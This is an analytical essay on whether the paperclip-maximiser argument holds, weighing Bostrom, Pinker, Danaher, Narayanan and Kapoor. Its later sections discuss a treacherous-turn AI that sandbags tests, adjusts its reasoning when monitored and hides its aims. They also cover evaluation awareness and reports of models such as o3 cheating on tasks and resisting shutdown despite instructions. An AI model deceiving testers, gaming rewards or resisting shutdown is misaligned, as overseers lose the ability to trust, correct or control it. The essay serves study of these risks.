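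The proof shows less than the paper's title might suggest. It rules out predicting everything the machine does, but not many of the particular things it does. When a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply, any beginner who knows the rules can predict the move. The proof also does not rule out forecasting results. Yampolskiy accepts this and gives Deep Blue as an example, since its makers did not know which moves it would play but did know that it would try to win.

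### Playing to lose

Now suppose that the stronger player is trying to lose, perhaps because she has bet against herself. She can give away her queen or resign, so her expected score against a player 800 points weaker drops from 0.99 to about 0, even though her skill has not changed. Her rating comes from games she was trying to win, so the formula predicts her results only in games she is also trying to win.

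If the beginner thinks there is a probability q that she wants to win, he should expect her to score about 0.99 × q. With q at one half, that comes to 0.495. Widening the gap between the players to 1,200 points raises it only to about 0.4995. Extra skill makes her more likely to get what she wants, but it tells him almost nothing about what that is. It could even mislead him, because a very strong player can lose in ways that look like honest mistakes, and her record then becomes poor evidence of her aims. (Danaher has asked how far people should take this suspicion when the player is an AI.)

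Yudkowsky says the result of Kasparov's game is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals." The forecast about the drive to the airport likewise depends on the friend wanting him to catch his flight. The examples therefore support the limited claim that someone who knows what a superior mind is trying to achieve can often predict that it will succeed, even if they can't say how.

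### Two replies that sound alike

People use the unpredictability of superior minds to defend two different claims. One is that we can't foresee how a superintelligence would win. The other is that its apparently stupid behaviour may have reasons we can't see.

Tyson plans to unplug or shoot the machine, and it is fair to answer that we can't foresee how the machine would win. He may find it hard to imagine how it could stop him, but a beginner finds it just as hard to imagine how he will lose to a chess master. A critic who won't worry until somebody describes the machine's winning plan in detail is asking for something that defenders couldn't provide even if they were right.

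But the answer assumes that superior ability decides the contest, and in some contests it doesn't. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses. Even in chess, a master who gives away enough pieces before the first move will lose to a much weaker player. Chess players normally start with equal armies, while people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the machine's own hardware. The 800-point gap shows what skill can do when both sides start equal, but defenders still have to argue that it could overcome the machine's initial disadvantages, or that people would give up their advantages themselves.

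The claim about hidden reasons directly answers the charge of obtuseness, and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer shows why it has some force. He imagines humans who work for ants and do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. These humans build bridges and help with defence, but they don't do science, because the ants have no concept of it. If one of them started looking through a telescope, an ant couldn't tell whether the human was doing research or being idle. People might be just as unable to judge what a superintelligence was doing.

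However, a defender of the paperclip story doesn't need hidden reasons. Anyone who knows the machine wants paperclips can see why it is taking the planet apart, much as anyone who knows the chess player wants to lose can see why she gave away her queen. Hidden reasons matter only if the machine's behaviour doesn't fit the goal people think it has. In that case, they are probably wrong about the goal, and they no longer have grounds for expecting paperclips.

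The same uncertainty also affects the forecast of harm. Suppose someone concludes, from everything people know about goals and resources, that there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence would destroy us. Suppose she also thinks there is an 80% chance that the machine would have decisive reasons beyond her understanding. She can't say which way such reasons would point, so in those cases the chance of destruction could be anything from 0 to 100%. Her overall figure then lies between 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and 18% + 80% = 98%. The more likely she thinks such reasons are, the less her argument about goals and resources supports her conclusion.

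Defenders of the thought experiment cannot consistently appeal to hidden reasons when the machine looks foolish and ignore them when it looks dangerous. Critics, likewise, cannot claim that a superior mind would surely see the folly of paperclips and stop if such a mind is beyond our judgement. The appeal to hidden reasons therefore answers the charge of contradiction, but it leaves neither side able to say much about what the machine would do.

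### Could a superintelligence think itself to a standstill?

In *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Corabi suggests that a superintelligence might become stuck in sceptical doubts and never destroy anyone, a possibility that people who expect disaster rarely consider. Philosophers have worried for centuries about how anyone can know that there is an outside world, or that the future will resemble the past. Corabi thinks that superintelligence might not help to solve such problems. Quirks of human psychology let people act without solving them, and a machine without these quirks might be unable to act at all.

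Corabi (2017) reaches a similar result through ethics in a companion paper, *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*. A superintelligence that reasoned about morality might adopt conflicting goals, which might leave it unable to act. He calls this a realistic possibility but says no firm conclusions can be drawn yet. He was still defending his argument from scepticism in 2025, in a discussion with the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn for Closer To Truth, *Joseph Corabi on Whether Superintelligent AI Could Defeat Itself*.

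Doubt about whether the world is real would not by itself stop a machine that chooses by expected score. The smiling-face machine gave 100 points to helping people and 1,000,000 to making tiny faces. Suppose it comes to believe there is a 90% chance that the world is an illusion in which nothing it does will score. The expected scores fall to 10 and 100,000, so it still prefers the faces. Any probability of illusion below 100% reduces both scores in the same proportion, so the choice stays the same.

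Corabi could reply that other doubts don't cancel so neatly. Perhaps every paperclip made here destroys two somewhere else. The evidence would be the same whether or not this were true, so the machine can dismiss the idea only by considering it unlikely from the start. Intelligence may not be enough to determine which starting assumptions are reasonable. A goal without a limit makes the difficulty worse. If the machine sees one chance in 10<sup>10</sup> that some bizarre ritual would produce 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips, the ritual's expected yield is 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips, which could be more than an ordinary factory would ever make. But such a machine would be more likely to do strange things than to do nothing.

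There is also a practical reason to doubt that the machine would freeze. Developers have no use for an AI that does nothing, so if a system stalled because it doubted that the outside world exists, they would change its training until it worked. In effect, they would give it something like the human quirks. Corabi's argument would then apply only to doubts that arose after the machine had become much cleverer than any version its developers had tested. That could happen, but I see no reason to rely on it.

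### Bostrom's three routes

Bostrom argues that a superior mind is at least partly predictable. In his 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*, he gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, even if we can't follow its thinking.

The most direct way to predict what a superior mind will do is to look at what its designers intended. If they can give a machine a goal that it will keep, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent machine will pursue it more effectively. This is the inference we draw from Kasparov's wish to win, and it is the only one of the three that could let us predict paperclips in particular. A factory owner would have to want paperclips and succeed in making them the machine's final goal, as in the no-limit story. He would also have to define a paperclip, including whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper.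 In the wrong-goal story the designers fail, so knowing what they intended does not help.

A second method is to look at where the machine's mind came from. If engineers made a superintelligence by copying a human brain in fine detail, it might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them as its abilities grew. Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt those motives. Heylighen makes a looser version of the same inference when he claims that language models, though not copies of anyone's brain, pick up values from human writing. By this reasoning, the machine would have recognisably human motives, which could include ambition or cruelty but would be very unlikely to include a passion for paperclips.

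The remaining method can be used without knowing the machine's final goal. By instrumental convergence, machines with very different goals would all have reason to stay in operation and gather resources. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have any of 1,000 final goals, only one of which is making paperclips, and 900 of them are easier to achieve with more matter and energy. The chance that its goal is making paperclips is then 0.1%, and the chance that it will seek more matter and energy is 90%. Bostrom expects superintelligent agents to pursue such instrumental goals, but says that their particular actions are not predictable.

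A defender can therefore predict harm without predicting paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares argue much like this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. They treat the machine's exact preferences and how it would defeat us as hard calls, but treat humanity's extinction as an easy one. The paperclip then stands for whatever the machine turns out to want, which is close to what Yudkowsky says he originally meant by it.

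The inference is weaker than the one about Kasparov. Part of it resembles the forecast about the coin, since it depends on how many of the possible goals would lead to the same behaviour. We know that every sequence of fair coin flips is equally likely, but nobody knows how likely an AI is to have each possible goal. That depends on how its developers train it, and they don't choose goals at random. If training strongly favours goals that are limited, short-term or considerate of people, it matters little that most possible goals are none of these.

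Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges an earlier step in the inference. Bostrom argues that gaining resources would promote nearly any final goal, so Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would otherwise have been, so whether an action counts depends on what "otherwise" refers to. On another view, it depends on how well the action fits the goal. He argues that both views undermine Bostrom's alarming conclusion. His criticism shows that "useful for almost any goal" needs to be spelled out. But that is easy to do for a machine whose goal is to maximise the total number of paperclips, without limit, because it compares its available plans by the number of paperclips it expects from each, and plans that secure more steel will often win.

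Bostrom cautions that a superintelligence might discover important instrumental reasons that people have never thought of, which would make its behaviour less predictable. Predictions made by the most general of his three methods could therefore be wrong because of reasons hidden from us. For instance, the machine might find a reason to leave inhabited planets alone. But nobody has suggested such a reason that would apply to most goals, while the reasons for wanting energy and materials are obvious. When guessing how an unknown agent will behave, it is sensible to give more weight to the reasons we can identify, as long as we don't mistake the guess for knowledge.

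A machine that seeks resources may still not kill anyone. States with conflicting goals often don't destroy one another, but this is partly because they fear what the other side could do, and a superintelligence might have little to fear from us. In the summary of Bostrom's view in Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024), the machine would spread from galaxy to galaxy and might decide that people are a waste of resources, or let them die through neglect. The article suggests a milder possibility, in which a curious superintelligence mines Mercury, Venus, Mars and the asteroids but keeps the Earth, with its people, as an "organism lab".

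This alternative assumes that the machine is curious about living things, which is as much a guess about its goals as the assumption that it wants paperclips. If a machine values only some quantity it can always increase, leaving the Earth alone means giving up whatever it could have made from the planet. It would do that only if people were worth more to it alive. Bostrom's third method therefore supports a forecast of serious harm only for a machine that can overcome human opposition and whose goal has no natural stopping point. The method doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

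## The machine that passes its tests: would anyone give power to a literal-minded AI?

Bostrom's three methods concern a superintelligence that already exists. Many critics think the paperclip story fails before that point, when people are still building the machine. They may accept that a machine could understand everyone perfectly and still want only paperclips, but they can't believe that engineers would let it run anything important without testing it first. This practical form of the consistency objection is based on how companies and governments already introduce dangerous technology. Bostrom answers that a clever enough machine would pass its tests on purpose. If he is right, it is unclear what a test could prove.

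### Pinker's two absurdities

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known form in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018, quoted in the magazine Skeptic). He calls the disaster scenarios self-refuting because they depend on two absurd assumptions. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

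The objection to the literal-minded AI is the consistency objection again. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), discusses familiar cases such as the paperclips, the dopamine drips and the tiny smiling faces. He argues that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. But earlier in the same essay he argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", which is why he doesn't expect clever machines to want to rule the world. He called the orthogonality thesis a fancy name for the philosopher David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence in a debate with Stuart Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute.

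Pinker therefore accepts the premise that defenders use to answer him, that understanding people's intentions is different from having the goal of carrying them out. His charge against the engineers doesn't have this problem and is the stronger half of his argument.

Pinker points out that nobody builds even simple devices to do one thing regardless of everything else. Cars have brakes, mufflers and catalytic converters as well as engines. In a letter published on Why Evolution Is True in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he wrote that even his food processor has a safety guard, and that no one would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. History also supports his argument. Governments and engineers used accident statistics to make machines safer, and death rates in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than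 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

This record shows that societies can learn to make machines safe, but they learned from accidents. Early factories and cars killed a great many people before the rules and designs improved. Learning from accidents works when the first failures are visible and limited. It is less reassuring for a machine whose first serious failure might kill everyone. A superintelligent machine might also work out how to get round its safeguards, which a food processor can't do.

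### Russell's answers

In his letter, Pinker accuses Russell of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it must have them. He thinks this is common among people who fear AI. In the debate, Pinker argued against Russell using Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call it building bridges. Pinker concluded that an AI that avoids idiotic mistakes is likewise just AI.

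The remark applies equally well to Russell. Bridges stay up because engineers learned to calculate loads and made the calculation part of their job. Russell compares people who worry about AI to a nuclear engineer who worries about a design flaw that could cause a meltdown. Such an engineer isn't against electricity and only wants the flaw fixed. Russell adds that Chernobyl shrank the nuclear industry by a factor of ten or more, so paying too little attention to the risk deprived the world of much of the benefit.

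Pinker draws the opposite lesson from Chernobyl. He thinks that exaggerated fear of nuclear power has done more harm than the accidents, because the world went on burning fossil fuels. He may be right about energy policy. But he blames Chernobyl on Soviet "bungling", and his argument about AI depends on people in charge of dangerous machines not bungling. One careless organisation with one sufficiently powerful machine would be enough for the paperclip scenario, so its defenders don't have to show that most engineers are reckless.

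Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* adapts a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* for a wider readership. According to Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, one argument he tries to refute in the book is that AI won't have destructive emotional traits unless people build them in.

Pinker makes a similar argument. He says that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection, that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. But Russell's coffee-fetching machine would avoid being switched off without any such urge. The iPhone makes no plans, so its passivity is poor evidence about a machine that does. The bee's sting protects the colony, and a paperclip maximiser would also sacrifice itself if that led to more paperclips, but self-sacrifice usually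 wouldn't have that effect.

### An errand for paperclips

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the practical objection more precise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A literal-minded robot might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the clips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations don't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones, so a literal-minded system would fail long before it could do much harm.

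This version is a better argument against the literal-order story than Pinker's because it only requires the engineers to notice that the robot has stolen something, not to be wise. It also works whether the robot misunderstood the errand or understood it and followed its literal wording anyway, since the theft is visible in both cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some training methods are likely to cause problems, most notoriously rewarding a system for maximising a single score over a long period. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle one area, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such systems to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations.

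However, a literal-minded system fails a test only if the test measures the purpose of the task and not just its literal wording. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* cites YouTube's recommendation system, which maximised engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation. A company that checks such a system by measuring engagement will find that it does very well. The recommender's harm was also harder to notice than the stolen paperclips, because it was spread thinly over a huge audience. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that YouTube never gave its recommender control of a power grid, and that they think such ordinary harms deserve more attention.

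The argument also depends on who does the testing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cautious institutions. Courts and hospitals often adopt new methods decades after their invention, but the reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and may not test at all. Its example is an untested update to Grok, the AI built into a social media site. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it for facts.

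The Grok episode refutes the claim that nobody releases an AI without testing it. It is weaker evidence about the paperclip scenario, because Grok controlled only its own posts and people noticed its faults almost at once. The company did react to the visible misbehaviour, although only after release.

AI Futures Project also reports a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing the institutions they work for. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes the same change more generally, with AI carrying out a request faster than earlier technologies did and fewer people having to agree to it beforehand.

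The reply's most important point is that AI companies are the first to use their own systems. They are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and keen to have it speed up their research. A system could therefore gain a good deal of influence over the design of its successors without first proving itself in a series of outside jobs. Pinker writes that without human cooperation a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", but people in these companies would be cooperating with it from the beginning.

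### A machine that behaves itself

So far the machine's faults have been visible to anyone who looked. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the machine hides its faults until it is too strong to stop, because people will release it and give it more to do if it behaves well.

Bostrom suggests that an AI might hide not only by behaving well but also by deliberately failing some of its harder tests, so that its progress alarms nobody. If its programmers were secretly monitoring its code and reasoning, it might guess this and adjust its thinking accordingly. It might even provoke them into terminating it if it predicted that they would build a successor with a similar goal.

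A treacherous version of Narayanan and Kapoor's robot would instead stop at red lights, pay for the paperclips and bring back the receipt. After enough errands like this, its owner might let it manage the stockroom. This answers both of Pinker's charges, because the owner tested the machine and it made no blunder.

But to fool careful testers, a machine has to know what they want, what would alarm them, and what they would accept as a sign of good character. That is the understanding the critics said it must have. A defender who relies on the treacherous turn has therefore given up the popular version of the paperclip story, in which the machine is like a genie that doesn't grasp what its owner meant. The danger in the defender's version is that the makers have misunderstood the machine.

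The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Skeptic quotes, hopes that this understanding would make the machine safe. He says an AI that wants anything will live among people who punish it for behaving badly, so it will have to develop a human-like moral sense. By the time it can imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, he thinks, it will know that doing so would be wrong. Punishment does teach a machine which actions people punish, but the smiling-face machine with two plans used that knowledge to decide when it was safe to misbehave.

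The treacherous turn also requires more of the machine than literal-mindedness does. Like the smiling-face machine that waits, it has to care about the future and expect nobody to change its goal in the meantime. It also has to understand its own situation and pass up every early opportunity that might expose it. Pinker complained in 2023 that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption to another (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023), and the complaint has some force here. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time, or about 66% of the time at 90% each. The conditions are probably not independent, since a machine that can make long plans is also likely to understand its situation.

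### What a passed test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how differently tests work on the two kinds of machine. Suppose a new, untested machine has an 80% chance of being sound, a 15% chance of being literal-minded and a 5% chance of being deceptive. A sound machine passes every test. A literal-minded one has a 0.8 chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing 20 in a row is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. By Bayes' rule, the machine's record changes the three probabilities as follows.

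| Evidence | Sound | Literal-minded | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 20 passes, if a deceptive machine never slips | 93.9% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| 500 passes, if a deceptive machine never slips | 94.1% | about 0% | 5.9% |
| 500 passes, if a deceptive machine slips once in 100 tests | 99.96% | about 0% | 0.04% |

If a machine passes twenty tests, it is very unlikely to be literal-minded, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A perfect deceiver would pass every test, so perfect deceivers make up a slightly larger share of the remaining machines as the literal-minded ones drop out. But enough testing will almost certainly expose a deceiver that makes a mistake in one test out of a hundred. The value of testing therefore depends mainly on how close to perfect the deception is.

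Redesigning a system that fails, as they propose, needs some care for the same reason. The next version is safer if engineers find out why the robot stole the paperclips and correct the cause. But if the engineers only adjust it until it stops failing, they may get a robot that steals when nobody is checking, and both versions would have the same record of passed tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, and note that testing for it is already a standard part of safety evaluation. Defenders can examine the system's internals as well as its behaviour. They can put safeguards outside the AI, so that no single failure is fatal, and they can use other AIs to help detect deception. Each of these measures would make deception more likely to fail.

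AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time to find something better. It doubts that they would hold against a much more capable opponent, and borrows a joke about computer security from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password is enough against ordinary criminals but not against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. People who expect to face a foreign intelligence service also have to make sure that their own staff aren't working for it. Similarly, developers would need an AI that doesn't want to harm them, not just one they watch closely. The disagreement is thus largely about how far AI will surpass the people and tools that check it, which neither side's argument about testing settles.

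### Danaher's comparison with God

If a machine could hide its aims perfectly, its good behaviour would not be evidence that those aims were good. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher compares this conclusion with an argument some religious philosophers use to defend belief in God.

They are answering the problem of evil, the argument that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Philosophers call an evil gratuitous if no greater good requires it. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe argues that its pain doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and that this is evidence against God's existence.

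Sceptical theists deny that suffering is probably pointless just because it seems so. They argue that people know only some of the goods and evils that exist and some of the connections between them, and have no good reason to think that this sample is representative. For all anyone can tell, the deer's suffering is necessary for some good beyond human understanding.

Critics of Bostrom also reason from appearances. They propose testing an AI many times in a "box", a sealed environment that simulates real situations. If it always seems benevolent, they argue, it probably is, and they can let it out. Bostrom replies that the AI may have a longer-term plan than its testers can see. The critics start from apparent goodness and Rowe from apparent evil, but the reply to both is that a far greater mind may have purposes that its observable effects don't reveal.

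Danaher finds several signs that Bostrom means the point to be this sweeping, though he considers the possibility that some amount of evidence might satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against one proposal after another for controlling an AI, and he warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. He also doubts that developers will reliably see the problem, and elsewhere he argues that people should take even a fairly improbable threat of extinction seriously.

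The parallel matters to Danaher because critics think sceptical theism has intolerable consequences. In one example, someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and in agony. Anyone would think the walker should help, but a sceptical theist has to admit that the child's suffering might serve a greater good, and so can't be confident that a rescue would be right. Other critics add that God might have reasons beyond our understanding for lying to us, in which case believers couldn't trust scripture. These critics want sceptical theists to see where their principle leads and give it up.

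Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has similar consequences, though only for how people deal with AI. If an AI can pretend to be stupid, an existing one might be doing so now. In the paper, he suggested that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won a television quiz, might be hiding its abilities. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objected that people know enough about how such systems work to rule this out. In his summary for the think tank IEET, Danaher conceded that he had pushed the idea too far. He still held that nobody knows what the beginning of deception would look like, so developers could easily miss it.

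### Absurd, or worse than Bostrom thinks?

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn is an absurd idea that needs to be revised or abandoned, because it seems to make every test worthless. Engineers constantly infer a machine's future behaviour from its past behaviour, and so far this has worked fairly well. Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people sensibly ignore this when they make plans. Danaher suggests that they might ignore Bostrom for the same reason and continue with cautious testing.

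The comparison with Hume is weak, because Hume's doubt about induction applies equally to everything, while Bostrom has a particular reason for doubting an AI. The sun doesn't rise in order to influence what people expect, but a machine that wants more power than its testers would knowingly give it has a reason to influence what they believe. Similarly, a shopkeeper installs a hidden camera because people who steal try not to do so in front of her, not because she doubts induction.

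The same point limits the parallel with sceptical theism. Sceptical theists appeal to reasons that nobody can understand, but the reason for the treacherous turn is easy to understand. Danaher illustrates it with an academic who pretends to have no interest in a colleague's research so that he can steal it. The treacherous turn therefore avoids the problem with the stronger chess player, where a superior mind's hidden purposes could lead it to do anything. Danaher's parallel fits Bostrom's more exotic suggestions better, such as the AI that arranges its own termination. The more a defender relies on schemes of that kind, the closer they come to saying that whatever an AI does is consistent with treachery.

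Even then, the idea would be untestable by observing behaviour, but not absurd. In the table, 500 passed tests leave the chance of a perfect deceiver at about 6%, close to where it began. Someone who started at one in a million would still be at about one in a million after the tests. The treacherous turn explains why good behaviour may not be reassuring, but it isn't evidence that a machine is deceptive.

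Danaher's other conclusion is that people should be much more worried than Bostrom is. If outlandish scenarios are possible for a superintelligence, and testing can't exclude them, then perhaps everybody should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against us. He adds that God's critics at least have the whole world as evidence, since believers hold that God made and sustains it, while an AI's testers have only what it does in an artificial box. Even an AI that makes people better off for years could still be a disaster in the end.

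This conclusion also goes too far. The call to stop *all* research depends on the possibility that simple existing systems are hiding something, and Danaher gave that up after Sotala's criticism. He therefore also loses the case for being suspicious of every AI, whatever its abilities. A narrower worry remains about systems capable enough to deceive their testers. If someone thinks there is a serious chance that such a system has dangerous aims, and was counting on tests to lower their estimate of that chance, the treacherous turn is a good reason to wait for better tests. It is not a reason to scrap less capable systems, such as self-driving cars.

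Danaher asks how likely a scenario must be before it should affect anyone's decisions, which he calls the question of modal standards. He suspects that the standard in debates about AI is absurdly low. Pinker made the same complaint to Russell in stronger terms, saying that if any chance of extinction justifies any expense, people would have to take precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Danaher notes, however, that taking the risk from AI seriously doesn't mean acting on an infinitesimal probability, and suggests that 5% or 10% might be enough.

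Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. AI Futures Project answers that uncertainty is no reason to act as if we knew there was no danger. In early March 2020, some people predicted a pandemic from the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan, while others replied that this required too many unproven assumptions. The example shows that a forecast based on unproven assumptions can be right, but it doesn't show that the forecast of catastrophic misalignment is right, because an absurd forecast can also require only a few such assumptions.

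### Knowing that it is a test

How much a test reveals also depends on whether the machine knows it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can increase during training.

A machine can recognise a test without cheating on it, just as an office worker who knows that an alarm is only a drill may still intend to leave the building in a real fire. But a deceptive machine would need to recognise tests, and the more it recognised, the less developers would learn from them. Suppose the machine in the last row of the table behaved perfectly in every test it recognised and slipped in one in 100 of the others. If it recognised 20% of its tests, 500 passes would still reduce the chance that it was deceptive to about 0.1%. If it recognised 99%, the same record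 would leave the chance at 5.6%, higher than before testing began. Developers therefore have a reason to make tests harder to tell from ordinary work as evaluation awareness rises.

Tests can still uncover faults that change what a company does. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and internal tests show that the model doesn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor would all expect the developer to cancel the release, even if that delayed its newest product.

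But the company could still use the model itself after cancelling a public release. The tests in this example also catch a model that oversteps its limits where its developers can see it. If a model kept to those limits because it recognised the test, the developers would not have this reason to hold it back.

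## Language models that cheat on tasks they understand

If someone asks a current language model how to get everything off the floor, it will suggest picking up the toys and moving the chairs, not taking up the floorboards as the literal-minded household robot did. Language models can usually infer the unstated parts of a request. Many machines in the older stories about AI risk fail to do this, so critics and defenders have argued since 2023 about what the models' ability proves. Some models have since complicated the argument by cheating on tasks whose purpose they seem to understand.

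### Barnett and the value function

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should now expect alignment to be easier than they once thought. His evidence was that GPT-4 generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His claim is about a different task, value identification, which means specifying for a machine which outcomes are valuable. A machine that merely understands people doesn't solve this problem for its builders, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent. They need a function they can consult that takes any outcome and returns how good it is.

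He thinks MIRI presented this as a hard problem in its own right. In an essay by Yudkowsky about wishes, someone wants his mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre, so the genie throws her out. A safe wish would have to mention her health, and then everything else he cares about. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He also distinguished choosing an objective from getting the machine to pursue it, and said both needed work.

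Barnett thought GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first problem, because it can evaluate an outcome described to it about as well as an ordinary person would. He expected later models to do this for pictures and other kinds of input too, so that developers could use their answers as an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that having the function would make another machine care about them.

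The argument considerably weakens the literal-order story and also bears on the slogan that the genie "knows but doesn't care". Barnett points out that the genie in the essay of that name cares intensely about the function its programmers wrote, so it isn't disobedient. Programmers have less to fear from such a genie if they can give it a function that includes ordinary human judgement. But the function would still have to give sensible scores to the strange outcomes a powerful machine could find, and GPT-4's answers to familiar ethical questions are weak evidence about those.

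### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He thought good predictions would do little to help with that, just as smooth ball bearings would do little to help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

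Barnett objected that this answered a claim he hadn't made. Another reader restated his point by saying that human values may be complex, but a program can include a short instruction to ask GPT what's good instead of listing them. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary. A sceptic answered that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. A further reader replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and follow its reasoning at every step. That is a fair defence of using the model as an adviser, but the machine still needs a motive to take the advice.

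Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, expected understanding to come more easily than good motives because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A flaw in reasoning that spoils its grasp of human psychology will probably cause noticeable mistakes in economics and astrophysics too. But caring less about human welfare needn't make it worse at astrophysics.

One participant answered that training discourages whatever developers penalise. If half of the examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs, and it corrects the model more finely as the model improves. Bensinger replied that a machine with an unrelated goal could do well on all of those examples because it had worked out that doing well served its goal, and training would then not select against the machine.

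Whether a bad motive lowers a model's reward depends on what its developers check. If a test is faulty and they check only whether the program passes it, a model that tries to get past the test will receive more reward than one that tries to write a good program.

Both camps made some concessions about the history. Bensinger wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. In one of the replies that Barnett quotes, the writer concedes that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett thinks the current arguments for risk matter far more than the history.

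Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, answered that current models do care about people's preferences and about their own guardrails. He doubts that they would keep caring under much greater pressure to get results, or that these are the only things they care about. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a participant accepts that GPT-4 typically carries out instructions as intended. He expects this to end once a system is strong enough to earn more approval by deceiving the people who rate it.

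Researchers can partly test this version of the dispute by giving a model a task in which breaking the rules would raise its score and seeing what it does.

### Cheating after an instruction not to

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in four such situations. A chess game and a test in which the model faced being shut down came from earlier work by Palisade, a research group. An AI research task came from earlier work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The fourth situation was another shutdown test. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when instructed not to, and OpenAI's o1-preview came second. The results agreed with METR's and Palisade's own findings.

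A literal-minded machine should obey an explicit rule against cheating, just as the genie that threw the mother out of the building would have obeyed a second wish to put her down gently. o3's instructions included such a rule, and o3 broke it. It disregarded both the wording and the purpose of the instructions, so something other than the wording was guiding it.

Of the three Claude models given the same tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than both the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4. Cheating therefore doesn't simply rise with each new release, and a developer may be able to reduce it. However, these are quick tests, and the only judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the models under test. Using this judge is a small example of what Barnett had in mind, since the researchers relied on a language model to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct.

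### One model, three time horizons

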